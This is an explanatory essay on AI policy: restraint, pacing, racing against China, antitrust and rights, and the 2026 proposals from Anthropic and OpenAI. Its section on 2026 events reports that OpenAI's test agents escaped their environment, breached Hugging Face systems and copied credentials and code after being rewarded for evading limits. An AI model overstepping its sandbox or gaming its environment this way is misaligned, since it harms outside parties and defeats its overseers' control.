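# Slowing or Racing AI Development: Effects on Rights, Democracy and Concentrated Power

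## What restraint and racing mean in AI policy

Governments, researchers and technology companies disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance and how much the law should control its development. Some want legislation to slow development of the most capable systems, or to allow it only under certain conditions. Others want companies to compete freely, because they expect large benefits from the technology or fear that China will overtake the United States. People on both sides appeal to individual rights and democracy.

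Restraint means a law or binding agreement that delays, conditions or blocks the development or deployment of AI systems. Racing means developing and deploying AI as fast as competition allows, with few legal conditions, to stay ahead of rivals. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing would let model training and technical progress continue. Voluntary pacing by a company is not restraint in the legal sense, because the company can change its mind.

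### Rules on uses, on models and on firms

"Regulating AI" can mean at least three different things, and a government can do any one of them without the others.

Rules on use govern what an employer, a police force or a welfare office may do with an AI system, whoever built it. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. The ban left everyone free to build and train such systems, and it applied regardless of the vendor's size. Many rules on use are rules before deployment, which set duties that someone must meet before putting a system to work. The alternative is liability, which lets people sue after they are harmed.

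Limits on frontier models apply earlier, to the developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most lawmakers have identified these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the main thresholds: 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. A model trained with a number of operations between the American and European thresholds would meet only the European one.

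*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute as a proxy for capability and risk, and proposes raising the compute threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the frontier moves too quickly for any definition of a frontier model to last, and proposes regulating companies instead of models.

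In June 2026, the US federal government provided an example of a limit on frontier models alone. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer. The intervention created no rule on hiring or policing and did nothing about OpenAI's size. Because it was a request, it counts as restraint only to the extent that OpenAI could not refuse. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an undated blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, goes further and describes the administration as regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. It also counts three states with statutes on frontier safety. Unlike an unexplained hold, a statute lets developers know in advance what they must do.

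Limits on dominant firms concern market power. They include merger control, antitrust rules against monopolists, and special duties for very large platforms. Canada's Competition Act, for instance, presumes that a merger harms competition if it leaves a market more concentrated than a fixed numerical test allows. The test is the same in every industry and does not limit how fast a company may train AI models. A government can keep such a test without favoring slower AI. The Trump administration retained the merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies adopted in 2023, though Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) doubts that its officials will use all the theories in them.

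*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The proposal is meant to address the safety of frontier AI, though it can be mistaken for a limit on dominant firms. It could apply to a large developer even if a dozen equal rivals left that developer with almost no market power.

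Governments can combine these tools. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, recommends frontier rules to complement rules on use. It also warns that strict, broad rules in one country could deny its citizens the benefits of AI while doing little to reduce risk worldwide.

### Rights, institutions and concentrated power

Four rights come up most often in this debate:

- **Privacy** is a person's control over information about them. AI makes it cheap to recognize faces in a crowd, or to infer someone's health or politics from scattered records.
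- **Equal treatment** is at risk when, say, a hiring system learns from a company's past decisions and marks down the applicants whom that company used to reject.
- **Due process** entitles people to notice, reasons and a fair hearing before the state takes something from them. A welfare office that stops a payment because of a score no official can explain has denied all three.
- **Free expression** can suffer under either course. Officials can use AI to find and silence critics, but a law on what models may produce can also restrict what people may write and read.

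In the United States, the constitutional guarantees of due process and free speech bind governments but mostly not private companies. Someone wronged by a private employer's software generally needs a statute to rely on. A country that races to develop AI with few statutes in place therefore protects its residents better against misuse by government than by companies, at least on paper.

The institutions at stake are the elections, courts, legislatures and free press that enforce these rights. All of them need information that powerful people would rather keep secret. Legislators can summon executives and put them under oath, judges can order a company to hand over documents, and reporters can publish what insiders tell them. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) points out that AI companies know most about their own systems and have a commercial interest in how the law treats them, while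 governments that could demand answers also want their countries to lead in the technology.

Power is concentrated when a few people control economic, political or coercive resources and others cannot effectively check them. Corporate concentration would occur if so many businesses and public offices depended on one developer's models that none could realistically leave. State concentration would occur if a government used AI to watch or coerce its population without needing the cooperation of many officials, or if a country used AI to dominate others. Personal concentration means that one individual runs a company or a state and nobody can overrule them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named all three in September 2026 when he spoke of too much power for one person, one company or lab, or one country, as quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026).

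A measure that limits one kind of concentrated power can increase another. Requiring an agency to approve each frontier model shifts power from companies to the agency's head. How much power the head gains depends on whether the agency works from published criteria and whether a court can review its decisions. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Taken literally, that would limit corporate power by concentrating power in the president.

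### Measuring market concentration

Only the corporate form, of the three, has a standard measure. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, and one with many small firms scores close to zero. US agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

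Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The smallest then closes, and its customers go to the other three in proportion to their market shares, so each remaining share grows by a factor of 1/0.9.

| Firm | Share before (%) | Squared | Share after (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 44.4 | 1,975 |
| B | 30 | 900 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 22.2 | 494 |
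| D | 10 | 100 | – | – |
| HHI | | 3,000 | | about 3,580 |

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. Firm D held a tenth of the market but contributed only 100 of the original 3,000 points. The index rose because Firm D's customers moved to firms that were already large. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which fell from 3.3 to 2.8.

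If firm A had bought D instead, the index would have risen further, to 3,800. Canadian law would presume that merger anticompetitive, though the companies could try to rebut the presumption. According to CRA's *Does Your Merger Trigger Canada's Rebuttable Structural Presumption* (2026), the presumption applies when a merger adds more than 100 points and either takes the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. But when D leaves the market on its own, perhaps because it cannot afford to comply with a new safety law, there is no merger to review.

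The index also depends on how someone defines the market, since a developer may have a large share of chatbot use and a small share of business software. And it does not measure the power of states or individuals. Ten equal firms produce a low score of 1,000, even if one ministry can read all ten firms' data.

### How the question became urgent in 2026

The June request to OpenAI was a surprise from an administration that favored fast development, and Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported mounting criticism of the White House's limits. The most concrete evidence so far for slowing down came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models, working as a group of software agents, broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other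 developers. They accessed credentials and internal data there and copied private code.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report OpenAI published in August. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in late June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have reinforced the behavior, since models had sometimes earned rewards after getting around the limits of their environment. The company attributes the agents' actions to their attempts to complete the tests. By the time the report came out, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, so it is hard to treat the breach as one company's carelessness.

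People drew opposite lessons from the incident. Amodei, who wants the leading developers to slow down, grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. That forecast is a judgment that the incident alone cannot confirm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no single company working in secret would make AI safe, and called for broad access to AI for everyone who defends computer systems, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

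Calls for a slower pace had been building inside the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to create the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, the safety researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay on pacing the same week. It cites the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The heads of two competing companies, Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, agreed that development should slow.

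Trump turned it down within days. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, adding that the United States was well ahead of China and that the people raising the alarm were talking about things that would not happen. Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive of the risks, but it troubled him to see frontier companies beg for regulation, which felt to him like a "Trojan horse." At the end of the month, Trump and several of the companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

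On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, counts at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. AI's role in the result is less clear. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers, which house AI computers and use a lot of electricity, with helping Democrats in key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local contests and ballot measures, though voters did approve more than 30 measures to restrict data centers. Some of those votes may have been about electricity bills rather than AI. An October Reuters poll, cited in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), is better evidence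 of what people think about AI itself. It found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, and wanted new rules. The incoming Democratic majority plans to propose new rules.

### Three positions

Supporters of restraint want law to slow frontier development or attach conditions to it, so that safety work and public debate have time to catch up. Supporters of racing want few legal conditions because they believe prosperity and the lead over China depend on speed. A third camp cares less about speed than about who owns and controls AI. It wants to limit the largest firms through antitrust law and duties such as interoperability, which means letting rival products work with a firm's service on workable terms.

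They part on five questions:

- Do rules before deployment protect people's rights, or would liability after harm do as well at less cost?
- Does regulation strengthen the largest firms, either because small ones cannot afford to comply or through regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the firms they govern, to those firms' advantage?
- Does outrunning authoritarian states protect democracy, or does the race become a reason to drop democratic checks at home?
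- Does faster progress spread power as cheap and capable models reach more people, or does it concentrate power in whichever company or government is ahead when AI begins to improve itself?
- Who should decide the pace: the companies, the president, Congress, or the states, whose laws Congress can displace through preemption?

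## The case for slowing AI down by law

Supporters of restraint doubt that lawsuits, good intentions or competition will protect people from AI in time. Put as strongly as possible, their argument goes:

1. AI could cause some harms that nobody can undo.
2. Courts mostly act after a harm, so the threat of a lawsuit is poor protection against harms of that kind.
3. A society can change a technology most easily before it depends on it, though at that stage people know least about the effects.
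4. Competition punishes a developer that waits while its rivals carry on.
5. So slowing down requires a rule that binds all the leading developers at once.

Some harms from AI can be corrected. An employer whose hiring software turned out to be biased can reopen the applications and pay compensation. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once thousands of people have copies. The most serious harm would be AI systems permanently escaping human control. This has never happened, so people have to judge its likelihood from smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

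Liability prevents some harm, because a company that expects to pay damages takes more care. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent an accident big enough to bankrupt it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei calls for both regulation and liability. Companies would still have to pay for harm they caused through lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with every AI statute.

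The claim about timing comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality* applies this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, to AI, arguing that governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, and may have lost their chance if they act too late.

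The Collingridge dilemma does not by itself favor early regulation, since a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can later correct. Slowing down fits that advice fairly well because it lengthens the period in which people know something about the effects and can still act on it, though a permanent agency fits it less well.

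Legislators are also slow. Amodei (2026) observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He conceded that the right policies were hard to design before AI's radical effects had appeared, so Anthropic and others had asked for modest measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls.

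Competition may keep a voluntary slowdown from lasting, and game theorists have built formal models of the problem. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost." Yet caution sometimes helps a company compete. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in that practice. When Anthropic announced a set of delays on November 30, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. But those delays were only a few weeks long, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would treat a delay of a year. Amodei himself thinks legislation is necessary.

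### Two reasons for restraint, two sets of demands

Advocates who argue from civil rights start with people already subject to AI decisions, such as job applicants and benefit claimants. They mostly want rules on how AI is used, including bias tests before an employer or agency uses a system, notice to the people affected, a human who can overturn the result, and bans like San Francisco's on facial recognition.

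Some advocates want limits on frontier models because they worry that humans could lose control of AI systems that may not exist yet. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, focuses on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

These demands overlap very little. A 90-day wait at Anthropic would not help an applicant rejected by a ten-year-old program, and an audit of hiring software would not cover a model that its developer uses only in-house. Rules on use can also work one city at a time, but slowing frontier development fails if it leaves out a developer close to the frontier, which is why people worried about loss of control spend so much time on China.

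The two groups could even oppose each other over an agency that can inspect AI companies from the inside and stop their work. People who fear runaway AI would see it as a safeguard, but people who have spent years fighting police surveillance may want to know what else the government would do with that access. Still, neither group wants to wait for harm and then sue. Both could also accept Amodei's democratic argument for pacing, that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate.

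### Amodei's three steps

In his two essays, Amodei turns the worry about losing control of AI into specific demands. As Anthropic's chief executive, he is an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would come from organizations such as METR, which tests AI models independently. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Without these evaluators,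 outsiders could hardly tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

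Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei would keep export controls in place in the meantime. The United States and China have since taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomes, but a hotline is a much smaller step than a joint limit on training.

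Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. Models at the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He argues that if pacing gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they used the time to work on alignment, the risk would fall greatly. In Collingridge's terms, he believes people now know enough to act and still can.

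### Five principles for legislation

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier companies, based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
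3. **Embedded evaluators.** What Anthropic does voluntarily would become a duty for all frontier companies.
4. **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

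The power to block a training run is the most far-reaching. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, thinks it is close to a license to train. Regulators of most products can wait until a company wants to sell something, but a model can go wrong or be stolen while it is still inside the company. The Hugging Face breach supports Amodei here, because it happened during OpenAI's internal testing and a rule covering only commercial releases would not have prevented it.

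Someone would have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." The administration's June request to OpenAI had no such process. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power but doubts that any process could remove the contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. If that is right, even published criteria and court review would leave the agency's head with wide discretion.

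Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei suggested a similar cap in September but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. An inspector can enforce a cap by counting computer operations, without having to judge whether a model is safe, but a cap treats careful and careless developers the same.

### OpenAI's proposal

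Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They also warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

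To measure capability they suggest perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words (strictly, word fragments) that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would score 4, and one that gave each a probability of one half would score 2. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, points out that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that a model makes by reasoning before it answers. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

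Both Altman and Amodei want safeguards to keep up with capability, but only Amodei proposes an enforcer. According to Constantin, the OpenAI essay names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty, and Faisal found no mention of government involvement. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, so he sees some role for governments. But the November proposal would restrain AI development only if a law or binding agreement adopted it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the proposal does name a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

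Altman and Brockman also write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The companies that are supposed to check each other's power by competing would also have to agree with each other on the limits.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Anthropic has begun a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

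Suppose a developer produces a new frontier model every 90 days and stops all work on the next model during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, or by about 16 percent. Waits of 60 and 90 days would lengthen it by 67 and 100 percent.

In reality, researchers would keep working during the wait with the previous model, which they are already free to use. If it let them work at a fraction r of the pace the new model allows, a wait of w days would set them back by only (1 − r) × w days. The last two columns of the table assume, for illustration, that r is 0.8.

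| Wait (days) | Cycle if work stops (days) | Increase | Cycle if work continues at 80% pace (days) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 104 | 16% | 93 | 3% |
| 60 | 150 | 67% | 102 | 13% |
| 90 | 180 | 100% | 108 | 20% |

So the simple percentages are upper bounds, and the true figure depends on how much better each model is at AI research than the last. If new models were only slightly better, the wait would barely slow progress. It would slow progress most if each model greatly sped up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears. A developer might also avoid some waits by training a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before.

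Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each total is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. Lifland used the same group's modeling to estimate delays to earlier milestones, generously assuming that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Waits of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Both analyses rest on the same group's assumptions, so neither independently confirms the other.

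Still, the estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The waiting period does not have to supply all of that time, since an agency could extend the wait and the blocking powers might delay a dangerous model for much longer. But the waiting period looks weak, and it is the only part of the plan with a number attached.

Anthropic's other steps include delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, and holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Parekh's companion post (2026), Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Lifland's modeling suggests that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other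 research continues, though he thinks that estimate is slightly low.

### Slowing down or stopping

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's pledge to wait 14 days per generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that nothing advances during the waits. The pledge would then delay development by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström suspects that six generations is too many. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

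On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would produce a delay of 360 to 540 days, which is roughly the time he asked for. But that total, like the figures in the table, depends mostly on the assumption that research stops during the wait. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, unconditionally.

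Amodei answers that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes that people can build it safely. He also expects great benefits, including cures for most major diseases, perhaps within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he thinks delay would harm people too. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei claims careful work can make the risks small without arguing for it, and the case against stopping depends heavily on that claim.

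Lifland disagrees with him mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to need many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

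Amodei is closer to this position than he admits, judging by his own estimates. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and he would like to gain a year or two. Unless export controls widen that lead or China agrees to slow down too, the United States could not take the full two years and still be ahead at the end.

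## The case for moving fast and regulating lightly

People want AI companies to move fast under few rules for different reasons, and a person can accept any one of these reasons and reject the others. Some want the United States to stay ahead of China. Some think nobody should need the government's permission to build or use a tool. Others fear that licensing AI would leave a few companies and officials in control of it.

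### Staying ahead of China

The Trump administration argues mainly from competition with China. On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, it predicted that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem would set standards for everyone else and become richer and more secure. It takes a few more steps to turn this into an argument about democracy:

1. The country that leads in AI will set the terms on which others use it, and will gain a military advantage.
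2. Only the United States and China can lead at the moment, and the American lead is short.
3. The United States would use that position in ways that are better for democracy than China's government would.
4. An American law would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones alone.
5. So American law should not slow AI down.

In June, the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and still a White House adviser, estimated that the US led China in AI by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei's estimate is similar.

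Only the third step concerns democracy, and officials say little to defend that step. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Trump's worry that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win, and reports Senator Ted Cruz's preference for American killer robots over Chinese ones. Vance came closer to an argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Madhani and Adamson, 2025) reports his promise that American AI would be free from ideological bias and that the United States would never restrict its citizens' right to free speech. But for the third step to hold, American institutions would also have to keep later leaders to that promise when those leaders had far more capable AI.

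Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he wanted the free world to have it first. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because a country barely ahead of its rival could not stop to fix a problem without risking its lead. Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the plan in *d/acc* as racing to a decisive advantage and then more or less forcing China to sign an agreement limiting its AI hardware. He thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralized power. If someone has to limit computing, he would rather limit everyone equally.

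The main objection is that the race itself is dangerous. Coxon, the safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that racing China could be as dangerous as the race between companies, and hoped that Chinese developers would also agree to slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports Trump's answer that winning would help address the risks, though he did not explain how.

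Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads the AI race can use part of that lead for safety. This only works if the leader is willing to slow down at some point, and Trump's version of the argument gives the United States no occasion to do so. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that he has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is." *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that he rejected such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

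Officials also have a practical objection to legislation. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs Trump's AI task force, argued in an interview for Curi's (2026) *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that static rules could immediately become obsolete and have unintended consequences. This is a good reason to keep a fixed compute threshold out of a statute, but a weaker reason to reject an agency that can revise its own thresholds, which is closer to what Amodei wants.

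Kupor and other officials would rely on outside audits and reports made directly to company boards. They believe securities law gives these audits and reports consequences comparable to those of traditional government oversight, presumably because investors can sue a company that hides a known danger from them. But securities law protects investors, and people harmed by a dangerous model may not own shares.

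In practice, the administration has still intervened in the industry. An order Trump signed in June lets developers choose whether the government reviews their new models, and by October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Also in June, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House had to use export control law because the country had no AI safety statute.

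### Freedom to build without asking first

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote the best-known defense of the liberal argument in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try out new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most other problems as they appear. He mainly opposes the precautionary principle, which requires inventors to show that their inventions are safe.

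One argument for light regulation is that nobody can list the valuable uses of a new tool in advance, so a regulator who must approve each use will unknowingly block some good ones. Another is that existing law already applies to AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, and a negligent company can be sued whatever its product. Sacks inadvertently supported this second argument when he accused AI companies of wanting to slow down because they faced "massive product-liability exposure." If he is right, the threat of lawsuits is already making them careful.

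Vance took much the same position in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a vision of permissionless innovation and a rejection of European precaution.

Delay has victims too. If AI helps researchers find a cure a year later than it could have, some patients die in that year, as Amodei's father did before his disease became curable. Those patients are easy to overlook because nobody can say who they are. A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to settle. Suppose AI would save b lives a year once it was good enough, and a delay of t years would reduce the probability of a disaster that killed L people by p. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if

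p × L > b × t.

In a hypothetical case where AI would save a million lives a year and the disaster would kill 100 million people, a one-year delay would save lives overall only if it cut the probability of disaster by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely, or that a year's delay would barely reduce the risk, therefore has good reason to oppose the delay. The formula assumes that the delay postpones the benefits for as long as it postpones the dangers. A limit on training new frontier models might not do that, since researchers could keep developing medical tools with existing models.

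Access to capable AI can also help people use their rights. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask a model to explain an eviction notice and draft a reply. A student whose school has no physics teacher can ask it for patient explanations of the subject, and someone who struggles to write in the majority language can use it to write a clear letter to a newspaper. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compares universal access to AI with universal education and universal suffrage, two proposals that once seemed reckless.

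Requiring providers to prove in advance that their legal answers are safe could take this help away from people with no alternative. But a wrong answer about a court deadline could also cause the tenant to lose her home. The need for access is a stronger argument against strict rules on use than against limits on the next frontier model, because the tenant could keep using the current one.

Encryption is a good historical example for supporters of permissionless innovation. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, recount it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide from the police, so it restricted exports, proposed that software include a way in for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption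 software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example favors light regulation partly because encryption software cannot break into anything. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that Americans accepted greater FBI surveillance in response to terrorists' use of dynamite.

Supporters of restraint object that lawsuits come too late when a harm is permanent. Thierer's rule allows for this, because he accepts restrictions when someone makes a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm. The disagreement is then about whether the evidence is strong enough. Amodei thinks this year's incidents justify a law, while Trump calls the fears a hoax.

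Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, goes further. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until someone connects it to a system that can do something. He would regulate that connection by requiring anyone who links AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and by requiring safety checks and audits before deployment for some kinds of link. He does not support licenses for training.

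The Hugging Face breach blurs Howard's distinction between development and use, because OpenAI's models did the damage while the company was still testing them. Howard could answer that letting a model run as an agent already counts as use. But a rule on use would then have to cover a developer's internal testing, which would make it much like the rules on development that he opposes.

### Keeping AI out of a few hands

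Howard's larger argument is about power. He was answering a 2023 white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. It proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Howard thinks that would make matters worse, for reasons that build on each other:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they could guarantee it of a computer or a pen.
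2. A law that requires safe models therefore pushes developers to keep the full model to themselves and sell the public a restricted service.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it without limits, so they have far more power than people with only the service.
4. They can also use it to build the next model faster, so their advantage grows.
5. A licensing board then decides who may join them, which makes the board enormously powerful and a natural target for regulatory capture.

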